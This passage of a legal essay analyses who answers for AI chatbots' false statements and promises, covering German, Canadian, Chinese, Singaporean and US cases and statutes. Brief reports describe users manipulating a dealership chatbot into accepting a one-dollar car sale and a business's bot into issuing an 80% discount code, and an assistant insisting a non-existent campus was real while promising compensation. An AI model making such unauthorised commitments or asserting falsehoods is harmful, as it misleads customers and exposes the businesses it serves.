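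The judges expressly left open whether a company answers for false statements that a user provokes with leading questions. They thought the questions to Aesthetify's chatbot were neither slanted nor suggestive. That is a little generous for the first question, which contained the title that the chatbot then confirmed, but a patient could hardly have asked about the title any other way. In a 2025 copyright case about a language model's output, Munich judges accepted that responsibility can pass to a user who provokes the output, but not when the prompt is simple.

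### The order and the appeal

Aesthetify must stop describing its directors by any of the three titles in its dealings with consumers. For each culpable breach it faces a fine of up to €250,000, or detention of its managing directors if it doesn't pay. It also had to pay the association's €260, with interest, and the costs of the case. The order is against the company, although DLA Piper's title says the court held the doctors liable.

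The court granted the injunction even though Aesthetify had made the repair. German courts presume that a business that has broken competition law will do so again, and normally only an undertaking backed by a penalty removes that presumption. Because Aesthetify refused to sign one, a €260 dispute became a test case.

The judges granted leave to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice because the case raised new questions about attributing a chatbot's false information. In June 2026, DLA Piper described the case as "on appeal". CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), a law firm's case summary, lists the case that month as not final, with leave to appeal granted, but this doesn't necessarily mean that Aesthetify has appealed. The Federal Court of Justice does not seem to have ruled by early December 2026.

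### Negligence and no-fault liability

Rivers had to find that Air Canada had been careless and that Moffatt had relied on the answer and lost money. The judges in Hamm needed none of these findings. The association only had to show that Aesthetify's chatbot had given misleading answers that could influence an average consumer's decision. No patient had to come forward, and the judgment doesn't mention any who were misled.

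The German route is therefore much easier for a claimant, but strict liability applies only to the injunction, which orders the company to stop and does not award compensation. Consumers who want damages under the Unfair Competition Act must prove intent or negligence. Fault also matters if Aesthetify breaks the injunction, because only culpable breaches can be fined. The company could contest the fine if the chatbot's statement got past a well-tested filter in a way nobody could have expected.

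Each case could have ended differently under the other's legal system. In Germany, a consumer association could have stopped Air Canada's chatbot from misstating the refund rule before any passenger lost money, but Moffatt would still have had to prove carelessness to get the $650.88. In British Columbia, a patient who chose Dr. Rick because of his supposed title would have had to prove a loss, so she might have recovered nothing if the treatment had gone well and the price was normal.

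Both rulings could be tested against the email in which Cursor's support bot, Sam, invented a rule of one device per subscription. Rivers's reasoning doesn't quite fit, because an email isn't part of a website, but a reply from a company's own support address seems at least as clearly the company's. The Hamm court's reasoning fits better, because the German definition of commercial conduct includes dealings with existing customers, and Anysphere could presumably instruct its bot just as Aesthetify could. Loss would be the harder issue, since a user who bought a second subscription because of the email could claim its price, but one who cancelled in annoyance might have little to claim.

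In *Liability for AI*, Eckert (2026) expects Swiss courts to reach a conclusion similar to the German one under Swiss unfair competition law. Eckert also suggests that the principle in *Aesthetify* could extend to data protection, consumer contracts and claims by outsiders. This is plausible for attribution, but each area has its own rules about fault and loss, and the Hamm judges discussed none of them. Eckert advises companies to select, instruct and monitor their AI systems carefully. That is sensible, but a company that did all three would still lose under the Hamm court's main reasoning.

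### Why there are so few rulings

By early December 2026, American courts still did not appear to have decided a comparable case. The nearest ones that DLA Piper found in June were suits alleging that chatbots had practiced medicine or law without a license, product liability claims over harm to users' mental health, and defamation claims. None concerned whether a support bot's false statement to a customer counts as a statement by the shop or airline that uses the bot.

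Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026) write in *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* that South Africa has no reported case either. They think its courts might well follow Rivers's reasoning, because South African law already recognizes negligent misrepresentation and a 2008 statute forbids misleading consumers. A court in Hangzhou, China, has ruled on a chatbot's promise of compensation, a case that raises separate issues about authority.

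Complaints about AI-generated content sometimes fail. On June 1, 2026, three weeks after the Hamm judgment, a Berlin court refused a perfume company an injunction over AI-generated content about imitation scents (LG Berlin II, 2026). The company relied on trademark and unfair competition law, but it complained as a brand owner, not as a customer who had received a wrong answer.

Rulings are probably scarce because fighting a claim as small as Moffatt's, which was for $880, can easily cost more than paying it. Barry Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer, wondered in an interview with National Magazine whether Air Canada would have done better to settle, though he noted that it might have tried. Settlements set no precedent and usually leave no public record, so we learn more from the published cases about businesses that chose to fight than about how often chatbots mislead customers. The Hamm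 case reached a court because the claimant was an association, which had a reason to seek a general rule even though the sum involved was only €260.

### California's AB 316

Legislatures can act without waiting for such cases. California's *AB 316* (2025) added *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which applies when a plaintiff alleges that an AI system caused harm and sues someone who developed, modified or used it. The defendant may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". In a statement from her office, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, the bill's author, cited cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm. But the section refers only to "a harm", so it probably also covers a passenger's lost refund.

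The version of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) that Krell introduced in January covered only defendants who had developed or used the AI and did not mention other defenses. Legislators later added defendants who had modified the AI. They also let defendants present any other affirmative defense, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and evidence about the comparative fault of "any other person or entity".

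Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense*, an article for companies that deploy AI, calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". It is narrow because it leaves other defenses available. If Moffatt had sued in California, Air Canada could not have argued that the chatbot acted on its own, or asked the court to assign part of the fault to the chatbot, because the chatbot is presumably neither a person nor an entity. Air Canada could still have argued that it had tested the chatbot thoroughly and had no reason to expect this error, that a vendor had configured the chatbot badly, or that Moffatt should have followed the link.

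A company barred from arguing that "the AI did it by itself" could still make much of the same defense by arguing that "nobody could have predicted that the AI would do it." The claims are different, but the same evidence about how unpredictable language models are can support both. A company that makes the second claim, however, may be asked what it did to find out what its AI might do. Aesthetify made almost the same argument, and its judges answered that any careful clinic would have expected the question.

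AB 316's effect on attribution is less clear. A customer who sues for misrepresentation has to show that the company made a representation, so a company that says the chatbot's statement was never its own is denying part of her case, not raising a defense in the usual sense. A judge might still treat this as the forbidden argument reworded, since the section provides that the defendant "may not assert" that argument at all. But a judge could also read the section as covering only who caused the harm and leaving the question of whose statement it was to ordinary law. The first reading seems closer to the statute's purpose, because otherwise a company could avoid the prohibition by rewording its argument.

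AB 316 also creates no new claim. A customer must still prove what existing law requires, which in a negligence case includes a lack of ordinary care.

### Utah's rule

Utah acted earlier, and its rule mentions statements directly. In 2024, the Utah Legislature provided that it is no defense to certain consumer protection violations that generative AI "made the violative statement", "undertook the violative act" or "was used in furtherance of the violation". *S.B. 226* (2025) re-enacted the rule, effective May 7, 2025. After further amendments in 2026, the rule is now in section 13-77-102, with essentially the same wording.

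This wording comes closer than California's to settling attribution. A business can't defend itself to a Utah regulator by saying that its chatbot made the statement. But the rule covers only statutes that the state's consumer protection division administers and enforces, so a customer who sues for negligent misrepresentation, as Moffatt did, can't rely on it. The regulator must also still prove everything the underlying statute requires. If a statute applies only to businesses that knowingly mislead customers, for example, the regulator must show that somebody at the business knew.

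The two states' rules leave different arguments open to a company whose support bot has given a customer false information:

| The company's argument | California's AB 316 | Utah's rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The AI acted on its own | Barred | Barred for the statutes it covers |
| The sentence was the AI's, not ours | Unclear | Barred for the statutes it covers |
| We could not have foreseen the error | Allowed | Depends on the underlying statute |
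| Our vendor was at fault | Allowed, as evidence of comparative fault | Depends on the underlying statute |
| The answer was true | Allowed | Allowed |

Utah also requires some businesses to disclose that they are using generative AI. The Utah Legislature's *§ 13-77-104* (2026) protects a business from enforcement of that duty if its AI makes a clear and conspicuous disclosure at the outset of the interaction. The protection applies only to the duty to disclose, so if Sam had introduced itself to a Utah customer as an AI assistant, this section would not have protected Anysphere for the invented policy.

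In 2026 the Utah Legislature extended the idea to defamation with *S.B. 256*, under which a defendant can't fight a libel or slander claim by arguing that generative AI created the communication. According to a summary from the Better Utah Institute, the person defamed must first send the publisher written notice explaining what is false. If the publisher removes the content within 10 days, the claimant can recover only documented losses. This procedure suits a web page better than a chatbot, which may repeat the accusation to the next user.

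## When a chatbot's promise binds the company

Jake Moffatt complained about a statement of fact, so the tribunal did not have to ask whether Air Canada's chatbot had the power to commit the airline. A promise raises that question. A hotel receptionist doesn't need the power to set breakfast times for it to matter that she told a guest breakfast ends at ten. But if she offers him half-price rooms for life, the hotel's lawyer will first ask whether she had the power to make that offer.

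### Actual and apparent authority

An agent has actual authority to do what the organization has permitted, expressly or by implication. Apparent authority depends on what the organization has led the other party reasonably to believe the agent may do. Hinojosa, in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, applies both ideas to customer service bots and treats a bot's scripts and protocols as its actual authority. If a shop's system prompt allows discounts of up to 10%, a customer who is offered 10% off can hold the shop to it. A customer who is offered 20% off has to rely on apparent authority, but the 10% limit doesn't count against her, because she couldn't see it.

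The appearance of authority has to come from the organization. An agent can't create it by claiming to have authority, since otherwise anyone could bind a company by claiming to represent it. So if a shop's bot writes "I'm authorized to give you 20% off today", that statement doesn't help the customer show that the bot had authority. Her case would be stronger if the shop called the bot its sales assistant, invited visitors to ask it for a deal, or had honored its earlier discounts. It would be much weaker if the shop offered the bot only for tracking parcels.

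Hinojosa argues that companies should be bound by their bots' promises because they can prevent the errors and customers can't detect them. She attributes the customer's trust to the branded interface, the bot's official role and its "conversational assurances". The company is responsible for the branding and the role, but under the ordinary rule the assurances don't help bind it, because they are the bot's own claims. Her argument is also stronger for ordinary promises than for extraordinary ones, which customers can often recognize as errors.

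However, the rule about an agent's own claims assumes that the agent is someone other than the organization. If a chatbot is only an instrument, as DeMott and the court in Hamm thought, its claim that it can grant discounts is the company's own claim. A shop doesn't need anyone's authority to advertise 20% off on its home page. The choice between "instrument" and "agent" made little difference to attribution, but it could therefore matter for promises, where the instrument theory is harsher on companies.

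Even under the instrument theory, a customer must show that the bot's words looked like a serious commitment by the shop, because courts generally judge whether someone meant to be bound by how their words would appear to a reasonable person. On either theory, most cases will depend on what the customer could reasonably believe. That is harder to judge for a bot than for a sales manager, because people know roughly what sales managers can agree to.

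### The 100,000-yuan wager

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's promise comes from the Hangzhou Internet Court, a Chinese court for online disputes. The fullest account is 浙江法治报's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), a report in a legal newspaper in Zhejiang province. In March 2025 a man surnamed Liang began using a general-purpose AI assistant after accepting its user agreement. The same company ran the assistant and had developed the underlying model.

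*AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay* (Li, 2026) reports that on June 29 Liang asked the assistant, on a sibling's behalf, about applying to a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When he objected, the assistant insisted that the campus was real and added, "If the generated content is incorrect, I will compensate you 100,000 yuan." It also suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. It admitted the mistake only after he pasted in admissions information from the university's website.

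Liang did sue there, but for 9,999 yuan (about $1,400) rather than the 100,000. He argued that the false information had misled him and that the company had promised compensation. The court rejected the whole claim.

On the promise, it had to decide whether the assistant's words were a declaration of intent, the civil law term for an outward expression of a will to be legally bound. It held that they were neither the assistant's declaration nor the company's, and gave four reasons:

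- An AI system is not a legal person, so it can't be the company's agent, representative or messenger.
- The company had not used the model as a tool for setting or conveying its own intentions.
- General social attitudes and trading habits were still not enough to make it reasonable to rely on a randomly generated promise.
- Nothing showed that the company had ever indicated that it was willing to be bound by what the model generated.

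The first reason, that the assistant isn't a legal person, isn't enough on its own, because a ticket machine isn't a legal person either and its owner still has to honor the ticket. The other three reasons are narrower and more persuasive. They concern what this company did with its assistant and what its users could expect, which is close to what a common law court would ask about apparent authority. The third could also support a different result later, since trading habits may change once people are used to buying things through chatbots.

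The court then considered whether the company owed damages for the false information. It regarded generative AI as a service, so it applied ordinary fault liability rather than the strict liability that Chinese law imposes for defective products. The court reasoned that such a service has no single specific purpose or workable quality standard, that its output is not normally highly dangerous, and that the provider can't adequately foresee or control that output. It added that strict liability might hold back the industry.

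The court found no fault. The company had warned users and taken technical measures common in the industry, including retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up documents before it answers. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), an article by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, adds that the required national security filings for the model were complete. The court in Hamm was much less willing to accept limited control over a chatbot's answers as an excuse. But a clinic can predict that patients will ask about its doctors' qualifications, while a general assistant may be asked about anything.

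Liang also failed to prove a loss. He said he had missed a chance to apply and had spent money checking the facts and pursuing his claim, but he offered no valid evidence of actual harm. The court was not persuaded that the false answer had affected the application decision.

Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG dates the decision to January 2026, while CTILS puts it in December 2025. The court must have decided the case in December or earlier, because CTILS cites a post of December 29, 2025, on the court's official WeChat account, announcing that the judgment had already taken legal effect. Dai, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, also date the court's publication of the case to that day. The January date probably comes from the press coverage that followed. Neither side appealed. The full judgment was not public in February 2026, so the court's reasoning is known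 only from summaries.

### Why Liang lost and Moffatt won

The reasoning in the case is too narrow to support Ivy Liang's conclusion that AI providers "are not bound by hallucinated promises". CTILS describes the finding on the company's intent as made "under the specific circumstances of this case", which were unusual.

The assistant was a general-purpose one that would discuss universities, recipes or poetry. Its provider had not deployed it to negotiate for the company, and nobody seriously expects a company to bet 100,000 yuan on the location of a campus. Air Canada, by contrast, offered its chatbot to customers as a source of information about the airline, and the refund terms it described were ones an airline might well have. A passenger had good reason to expect the airline to know its own refund policy.

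The claims also differed. Moffatt won damages for a careless misstatement and did not need to show that the chatbot could commit the airline to anything. Liang's argument about compensation depended on such a commitment. His argument about the false information was weaker than Moffatt's because he couldn't prove fault or loss, so he would probably have lost in British Columbia as well.

It is less certain that Moffatt would have won in Hangzhou. If the Chinese court's first reason applies to every chatbot, the airline's bot couldn't have conveyed the airline's terms either. The other reasons would favor Moffatt, because a company that has a bot explain its refund policy is using it to convey its intentions. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* reports a harder Chinese example, in which an AI offered a security guard 100,000 yuan to sign his poetry with its company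 and proposed a signing date. The deal never happened. An AI company could conceivably buy poems, so the offer was less absurd than Liang's wager, but a general assistant's proposal still seems poor evidence that its provider had decided to publish poetry.

### Contracts that no person reviewed

Legislation in the United States also largely rules out the argument that a company can't have made a contract none of its staff knew about. Nearly every state has enacted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999. Minnesota's version of section 14, *Minnesota Statutes 2025, Sec. 325L.14* (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, 2025), provides that two parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the resulting terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person, for example when she does something,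 such as clicking "buy," that she is free not to do and has reason to know will make the program complete the transaction.

Despite its name, an electronic agent is just a program and doesn't need authority under agency law. But section 14 provides only that a contract may be formed through an electronic agent. It leaves the contract's terms to other law and doesn't make every chatbot statement an offer. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* points out that UETA also applies only between parties who have agreed to deal electronically. A dealer that closes every sale on paper could argue that it never agreed to sell cars by chat.

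The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) went further in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in July 2024. The Model Law has no legal force until a country enacts it. Article 7 attributes an automated system's action to the person who "uses the system for that purpose", unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. The user can't avoid attribution merely because the outcome was unexpected. The official guide (UNCITRAL, 2025) explains that the user is the person with the strongest link to the action. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its operating parameters and who benefited. When a shop's chatbot deals with customers, the user is almost always the shop.

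A company may not be bound by an automated action even if the action is attributed to it. Under Article 8, which countries can leave out, the other party cannot rely on the action if the company could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the company did not expect it.

A one-dollar car would easily meet the second condition. The first is less straightforward, because it is now well known that users can get chatbots to make absurd offers, and a customer could argue that the dealer should have expected one. The guide records a view from the drafting that an action is unexpected if the company would have refused the contract or insisted on fundamentally different terms had it known of the action from the outset. On that reading, the dealer doesn't lose its protection merely because it knows that chatbots sometimes make such offers.

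### Whose mistake, and who knew?

Under the older doctrine of unilateral mistake, a party that made a fundamental mistake about a contract's terms can also escape the contract if the other side knew of the mistake. The doctrine is hard to apply when programs make the contract, because nobody on either side knows of the contract when it is made. The leading decision is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

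Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 it changed some passwords and forgot to update the program that placed most of the exchange's orders, which left few orders on the exchange. The exchange's software then flagged two customers who had traded with borrowed money and might not be able to repay it, and automatically bought ether, a cryptocurrency, on their behalf at the best price available. The seller was B2C2, a trading firm whose programmer, Maxime Boonen, had set a default price of 10 bitcoin per ether so that his program would always have a price to use. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin.

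B2C2's program made 13 trades, selling about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, roughly 250 times what the ether was worth. Quoine reversed the trades the next day. B2C2 sued for breach of contract, and Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers had been mistaken about the price.

Four of the five judges held that the contracts were valid. Both programs were deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. The judges therefore looked at what the programmer, Boonen, had known from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. Quoine had to show that Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept his price, and that he meant to take advantage of this. The trial judge had found that he chose the price mainly to protect his firm if something unexpected happened. The majority also thought that the buyers had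 wrongly assumed the exchange would work properly, which was not a mistake about the terms of the contracts.

The period up to the contract matters because someone may discover a mistake after writing the program and leave the program running to profit from the mistake. The majority would take that knowledge into account, much as an earlier complaint can count against a company accused of fraud.

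Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what a trader in Boonen's position would have thought had he known what was happening. The answer was clear from B2C2's email to Quoine the next morning, which had the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", he wrote, and he would have let Quoine undo the trades because nobody had yet relied on them. His approach seems better suited to language models. Boonen chose the number 10, but nobody chooses the price that a language model makes up, so what its programmer knew may reveal very little about it. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* is about this gap. The trial judge in *Quoine* had also expected the law to develop once a computer could be said to have "a mind of its own".

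In an ordinary customer chat, the problem is less serious than it looks, because the company is the mistaken party and the customer's knowledge is what counts. She was present and read every word, so a court can ask whether she realized the offer was an error and may well find the answer in the chat log.

The majority's other point is less favorable to companies, because it could be used to argue that a shop whose bot gives away too much was mistaken only about how the bot would behave, not about the terms. The shop can reply that the programs in *Quoine* followed their programmers' instructions, while a bot that invents a discount does not.

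The question of whose knowledge counts will arise again when customers use their own AI agents to bargain. If a shopper tells her agent to find shops whose bots give absurd discounts, and it finds one, she would lose even under the majority's test because she knew enough in advance. If she only told it to find a cheap sofa, the majority would probably hold the shop to the price, while Lord Mance would ask what she would have thought if she had seen the price.

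### From a one-dollar car to a confirmed refund

In December 2023, people discovered that the sales chatbot at Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California car dealership, ran on ChatGPT and would also handle requests unrelated to selling cars. Futurism's *Wheeling and Dealing* reports that one visitor had it write computer code and others got it to explain the Communist Manifesto. Another user manipulated it into agreeing with any statement, then offered a dollar for a new Chevy Tahoe. AI Incident Database's *Chevrolet of Watsonville* records that the bot accepted and called this "a legally binding offer". The dealership removed the bot, according to Motor1's *We Tried To Buy A $1 Ford Bronco From AI Chatbots*.

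No court ruled on the Tahoe, but the user would almost certainly have lost. The dealership had done nothing to suggest that its cars cost a dollar. The words "legally binding" were only the bot's claim about itself, and the user had manipulated it into agreeing. Even if the bot's words counted as the dealership's own, the user knew the dealership didn't mean them, as unilateral mistake requires.

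Hinojosa describes a less absurd promise, reported in a February 2026 Reddit post about a small British business whose bot had no power to give discounts. A customer reportedly spent an hour persuading it to offer one and then to keep raising it, until it produced a code for 80% off. The ordering system rejected the code, but the customer still placed an order worth more than £8,000, paid a deposit and typed the code into the comments box. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit.

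The customer could point to a code from an official sales channel, and shops do sometimes sell stock at 80% off. But an hour of haggling suggests the customer was testing how far the bot would go. The business's own system also rejected the code, which was a warning that the discount might not be genuine.

The 2026 BMW Toronto case is closer. A customer named Giacomelli wanted to sell back his car, and the dealership's AI chatbot, "Quinn", offered him $27,162.79 (Canadian) by text message. When he asked for $28,000, Quinn said that "sounds reasonable" and suggested he come in at 3:30 that day to "lock in" the deal, according to The Autopian's *BMW Dealership Honors Terrible Deal Made By Its AI Chatbot*. Moments later an employee called to withdraw the offer and explained that Quinn was an AI chatbot. Carscoops reports that Quinn had never identified itself as AI. Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's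 okay to stub your toe* (2026) says the chatbot had confused the price with the amount Giacomelli still owed on the car. The dealership valued the car at about $20,000 but reinstated the original offer after CBC News called.

Giacomelli had a good argument on authority. The dealership had given its bot a human name, Quinn, and let it quote prices and book appointments, and a price about a third too high is not obviously a mistake to someone who doesn't trade cars. But he may not have had a contract yet, and he might have had the same problem with a human sales consultant. Under ordinary common law rules, asking for $28,000 rejects the offer of $27,162.79, and "sounds reasonable" followed by an appointment to "lock in" suggests that the final agreement was still to come.

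When a chatbot offers a plausible discount, such as 20%, the result depends largely on how far the sale has gone. Suppose a furniture shop's sales bot gives a customer a code for 20% off a $1,000 sofa. If the checkout accepts the code and charges her $800, the shop has sold her the sofa for $800, and the bot's authority hardly matters. The shop could cancel only if she knew that the discount was a mistake, and she would have little reason to think so because sofas are often 20% off. If the code fails and she pays full price because the bot assures her that the shop will refund the difference, she has to rely on apparent authority, and she has a reasonable case if the shop presented the bot as a salesperson. If the shop withdraws the discount before she orders, she probably has no contract, though she may still have a complaint about misleading advertising.

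Refund promises have another weakness in common law countries, where a promise generally binds only if the other party gives something in return. A customer who bought the sofa last month and then gets the bot to promise a $200 refund has given the shop nothing new in return. Her position is stronger if the bot promised the refund before she bought, or if she gave up a genuine claim in exchange.

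If she emails the shop to check and an employee replies that the refund is on its way, the shop can no longer argue that only a bot agreed. An organization can ratify a commitment made on its behalf without authority, as long as it knows what it is approving. The employee's reply can also count as a new promise by someone customers reasonably expect to handle refunds. The shop would have a better defense if the employee had only written "thanks, we've received your message" or had never seen the amount. Air Canada's representative admitted that the chatbot's answer was misleading but never promised Moffatt the money.

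## AI statements about people and firms outside the conversation

Customers of Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, cancelled contracts over a false AI Overview from Google, though the company had never asked Google's AI anything. It is harder to decide whether to attribute an AI's statement to the organization behind it in claims like this than in a customer's complaint about a refund.

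Air Canada could hardly deny responsibility for its own refund policy, but a search company has no special knowledge of a solar installer in Minnesota, and its users know that. It can argue that it only reflects what other websites say, as search results always have. But the search company has often trained the model too, so it has no separate developer to blame.

### Two publishers and somebody else's scam

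In January 2026 someone searched Google for Verlagshaus24, the online shop of a Munich publishing house. Google's autocomplete suggested adding the word *Betrugsmasche*, meaning "scam". The resulting AI Overview began with "Yes" and stated that the shop was known for dubious business practices. It listed features of the alleged scam, such as luring customers into subscriptions they didn't know they were buying, and advised readers what to do about it. Six days later, another search produced a similar text that also accused the shop of billing people after phone calls that never took place.

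The publishing house and its subsidiary GeraMond, which publishes books and magazines on technology and history, had no connection with the companies named in these texts. According to the judgment, LG München I (2026), the Overviews cited a law firm's warning that didn't refer to the publishers.

On February 2 the publishers sent Google a formal warning by letter and email. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that email address and directed the publishers to an online form, which they filled in. A search on February 10 still produced much the same accusations. Later the Overview changed to include a warning against confusing the publisher with the dubious company. On May 28, Munich Regional Court I granted most of the interim injunction the publishers had asked for.

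### Direct and indirect responsibility

German courts can order someone to stop violating another's rights without finding fault, but they distinguish two kinds of responsibility. A person is directly responsible if their own conduct caused the violation. They are indirectly responsible if they knowingly contributed to it, for example by supporting or exploiting someone else's conduct that they could legally have prevented.

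In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice held that a search engine that only helps users find other people's pages is at most indirectly responsible. It does not have to act until it receives specific notice of a violation that is obvious at first glance.

A search engine operator loses this protection if it makes the content its own (*Zu-eigen-machen*). It does so if a reasonable average user, considering all the circumstances, would conclude that it had visibly taken responsibility for the content. Courts are supposed to be cautious about finding that an operator has done this.

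The German test for whether a company has made a text its own closely resembles adoption in American securities law. Both depend on how the company's conduct looks from outside. The SEC asks whether visitors could reasonably infer that a company endorses the content it links to, and a German court could ask nearly the same question. But a German company that makes a false text its own can face an injunction without notice or fault, whereas an investor who establishes adoption in an American securities fraud suit must still prove scienter.

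Google argued that it had only displayed information from other websites. The judges disagreed, mainly because much of the content had no other author, though Vetrugno describes the whole ruling as a case of making content one's own. The Overviews had their own wording and headings and, most importantly, contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages, such as the publishers' connection to the other companies. Google had introduced the AI, and only Google could influence its algorithms, so the judges treated the result as Google's own statement. The reasoning in Hamm was similar.

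Some of the accusations, such as that the publishers ignored letters, might have come from customer reviews. For these, the judges relied instead on the finding that Google had made the content its own, at least to the extent that it had reworded it. This reasoning takes up only one paragraph of the judgment, but it could matter more than the rest. If rewording is enough, Google is directly responsible for a false claim in a review even when it summarizes the review accurately.

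### Why the search-engine privileges failed

Google relied on the 2018 ruling and on the Federal Court of Justice's 2013 decision on autocomplete, which also generally requires notice. The judges thought the reasons for those rulings did not apply:

- A search engine can't easily check whether a stranger's page is true, but Google can compare its own summary with the pages behind it.
- People could hardly use the internet without search engines, but they can use it without AI Overviews, because the links already make it navigable.
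- Autocomplete suggests a question, while an Overview gives an answer.

The EU's Digital Services Act, which protects companies that store other people's content, did not help Google either, because Google had done more than store content. The judges also worried that the publishers would have nobody to sue, since the linked websites had never made the invented accusations. If Google only had to act on obvious violations, the publishers might have been unable to stop less obvious ones.

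The point about comparing the summary with its sources is persuasive for the invented connection, which a comparison should have exposed. It is much less persuasive for the reworded reviews, because there the summary matched its sources. Google would have had to investigate whether strangers' complaints were true, which the 2018 ruling was meant to spare search engines.

Google also argued at the hearing that liability would make it impossible to use AI in search, but it offered no evidence. The judges added that Google would be liable even if it only had to check an Overview after a complaint, because the publishers had complained by email and through the form, and Google had not compared the text with its sources. A higher court could therefore uphold the order on the narrower ground that Google failed to check the Overview after a complaint.

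### What the order covers

The order prohibits Google from repeating eight accusations about the publishing house and seven about GeraMond, including accusations of scams, subscription traps and a connection with the other companies. Each breach can cost up to €250,000. The judges refused to limit the order to Germany. They awarded no damages because the publishers hadn't requested any.

Two requests failed. One concerned the claim that the publishing house worked with a particular debt collector. German law generally expects a speaker to show that a factual accusation is true if it seriously damages someone's reputation. Working with a debt collector isn't shameful, so the publishers had to show that the claim was false, and they hadn't. The other request concerned a statement that appeared in neither Overview. At most, readers might have inferred it themselves, and the judges would not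 prohibit Google from leading readers to an opinion.

This rule about proof puts a heavy burden on a company whose summaries of the web are treated as its own statements. Google submitted bad reviews of the publishers, but the judges did not accept unverified complaints by unknown users as evidence that the accusations were true. A review site that hosts such complaints doesn't normally have to prove them unless someone objects, but a company that turns them into its own statements may have to.

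Attribution might also have helped Google. Some of the accusations, including "known for dubious business practices", counted as opinions, which German law protects strongly. If the Overview was Google's statement, Google could claim freedom of expression for it. The judges accepted this in principle but gave it little weight, because the opinion came from an algorithm, expressed nobody's conviction and rested on false facts. The court could consistently hold Google liable for the words while giving them little protection as speech, because attribution only settles who answers for a statement. A court can attribute an opinion to a company without supposing that anyone there holds it.

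Google is contesting the ruling, as Jacqueline So reported in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (2026). No appeal decision seems to have appeared by early December 2026. German interim proceedings cannot reach the Federal Court of Justice, so that court can settle the question only in a full action, such as the Hamm case.

### The Berlin perfume case

Four days after the Munich judgment, Berlin Regional Court II (LG Berlin II) ruled for Google in another case about AI Overviews. A perfume company wanted to stop AI Overviews and Google's separate AI Mode from naming its brands in answers about "scent twins", cheaper perfumes that imitate well-known ones. It argued, much as the publishers had, that Google controlled the algorithms, created new text and at least adopted the content as its own, but the court disagreed on every point.

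The Berlin judges applied EU trademark law, under which a company infringes a trademark only if it uses the mark itself, controls that use, and includes the mark in its own commercial communication. The EU's Court of Justice had earlier held that Google does not use a trademark merely by letting advertisers choose it as a search keyword. The Berlin judges similarly reasoned that users who see a perfume brand in an AI Overview don't think Google sells perfume, even if ads for imitations appear above the text. The unfair competition claim failed because a search engine and a perfume company don't compete.

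The two results are compatible. A newspaper that publishes an article about imitation perfumes is responsible for the article, but it isn't using the brands to promote its own business. Google could likewise be responsible for the statements in an Overview about a perfume without infringing the trademark. The perfume company also did not argue that the texts contained anything made up about it, or that Google had ignored a complaint.

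The two courts' reasoning is harder to reconcile. The Berlin judges could have relied on commercial communication alone, but they also found that Google does not present the texts as its own, make their content its own or visibly take responsibility for it. This is almost the wording of the test that the Munich court applied. The Berlin judges thought a reasonably attentive user would recognize the texts as a new format for search results, even without references to the sources. They also found that Google does not determine the texts' content, because it depends on what other people have published and which patterns the AI finds in it. The Munich court, by contrast, treated Google's control over the algorithms as a reason to hold it responsible.

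Each court described part of how the product works. Google determines how the system writes summaries but not what the web contains. An accurate summary takes most of its content from other websites. But if a summary connects a publisher with a stranger's scam, and no website made that connection, the Berlin court's description no longer fits.

A later court could therefore hold Google directly responsible for what its AI invents and only indirectly responsible for faithful summaries. This seems a sensible compromise, although it would mean rejecting what the Munich judges said about the reworded reviews. Users also couldn't tell which sentences Google was directly responsible for.

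Two decisions from September 2025 are consistent with the Munich decision. Vetrugno reports that a Frankfurt court accepted in principle that an operator could be liable on competition grounds (2-06 O 271/25), and that a Hamburg court applied personality rights, which protect reputation, to a chatbot's fabrication (324 O 461/25). The Hamburg case is closer to Munich, which also concerned reputation and an invented claim. Vetrugno sees these two decisions as converging with Munich and Hamm. The Berlin judgment, which Vetrugno doesn't discuss, makes that trend look less certain.

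### Section 230 and AI output

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act addresses almost exactly the point that divides Munich and Berlin. Under it, an online service may not be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that comes from "another information content provider". The statute defines such a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information (quoted in Browning 2026, *Libel by Chatbot?*). This rule against attribution is the main reason Google isn't liable in American courts for defamatory pages in its search results. If it covered AI output, most defamation claims over that output would fail before a court considered whether the statement was false.

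The words "in whole or in part" make this defense difficult, because a company that helped create the defamatory content is a provider of it. AI companies may reply that a chatbot only "remixes" what other people wrote. The Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* argues that this reply should fail when the false information did not exist anywhere before the chatbot produced it. It also cites law professor Eugene Volokh's observation that all human speech rearranges words the speaker has encountered, which means the remix theory would also free novelists from responsibility for their novels.

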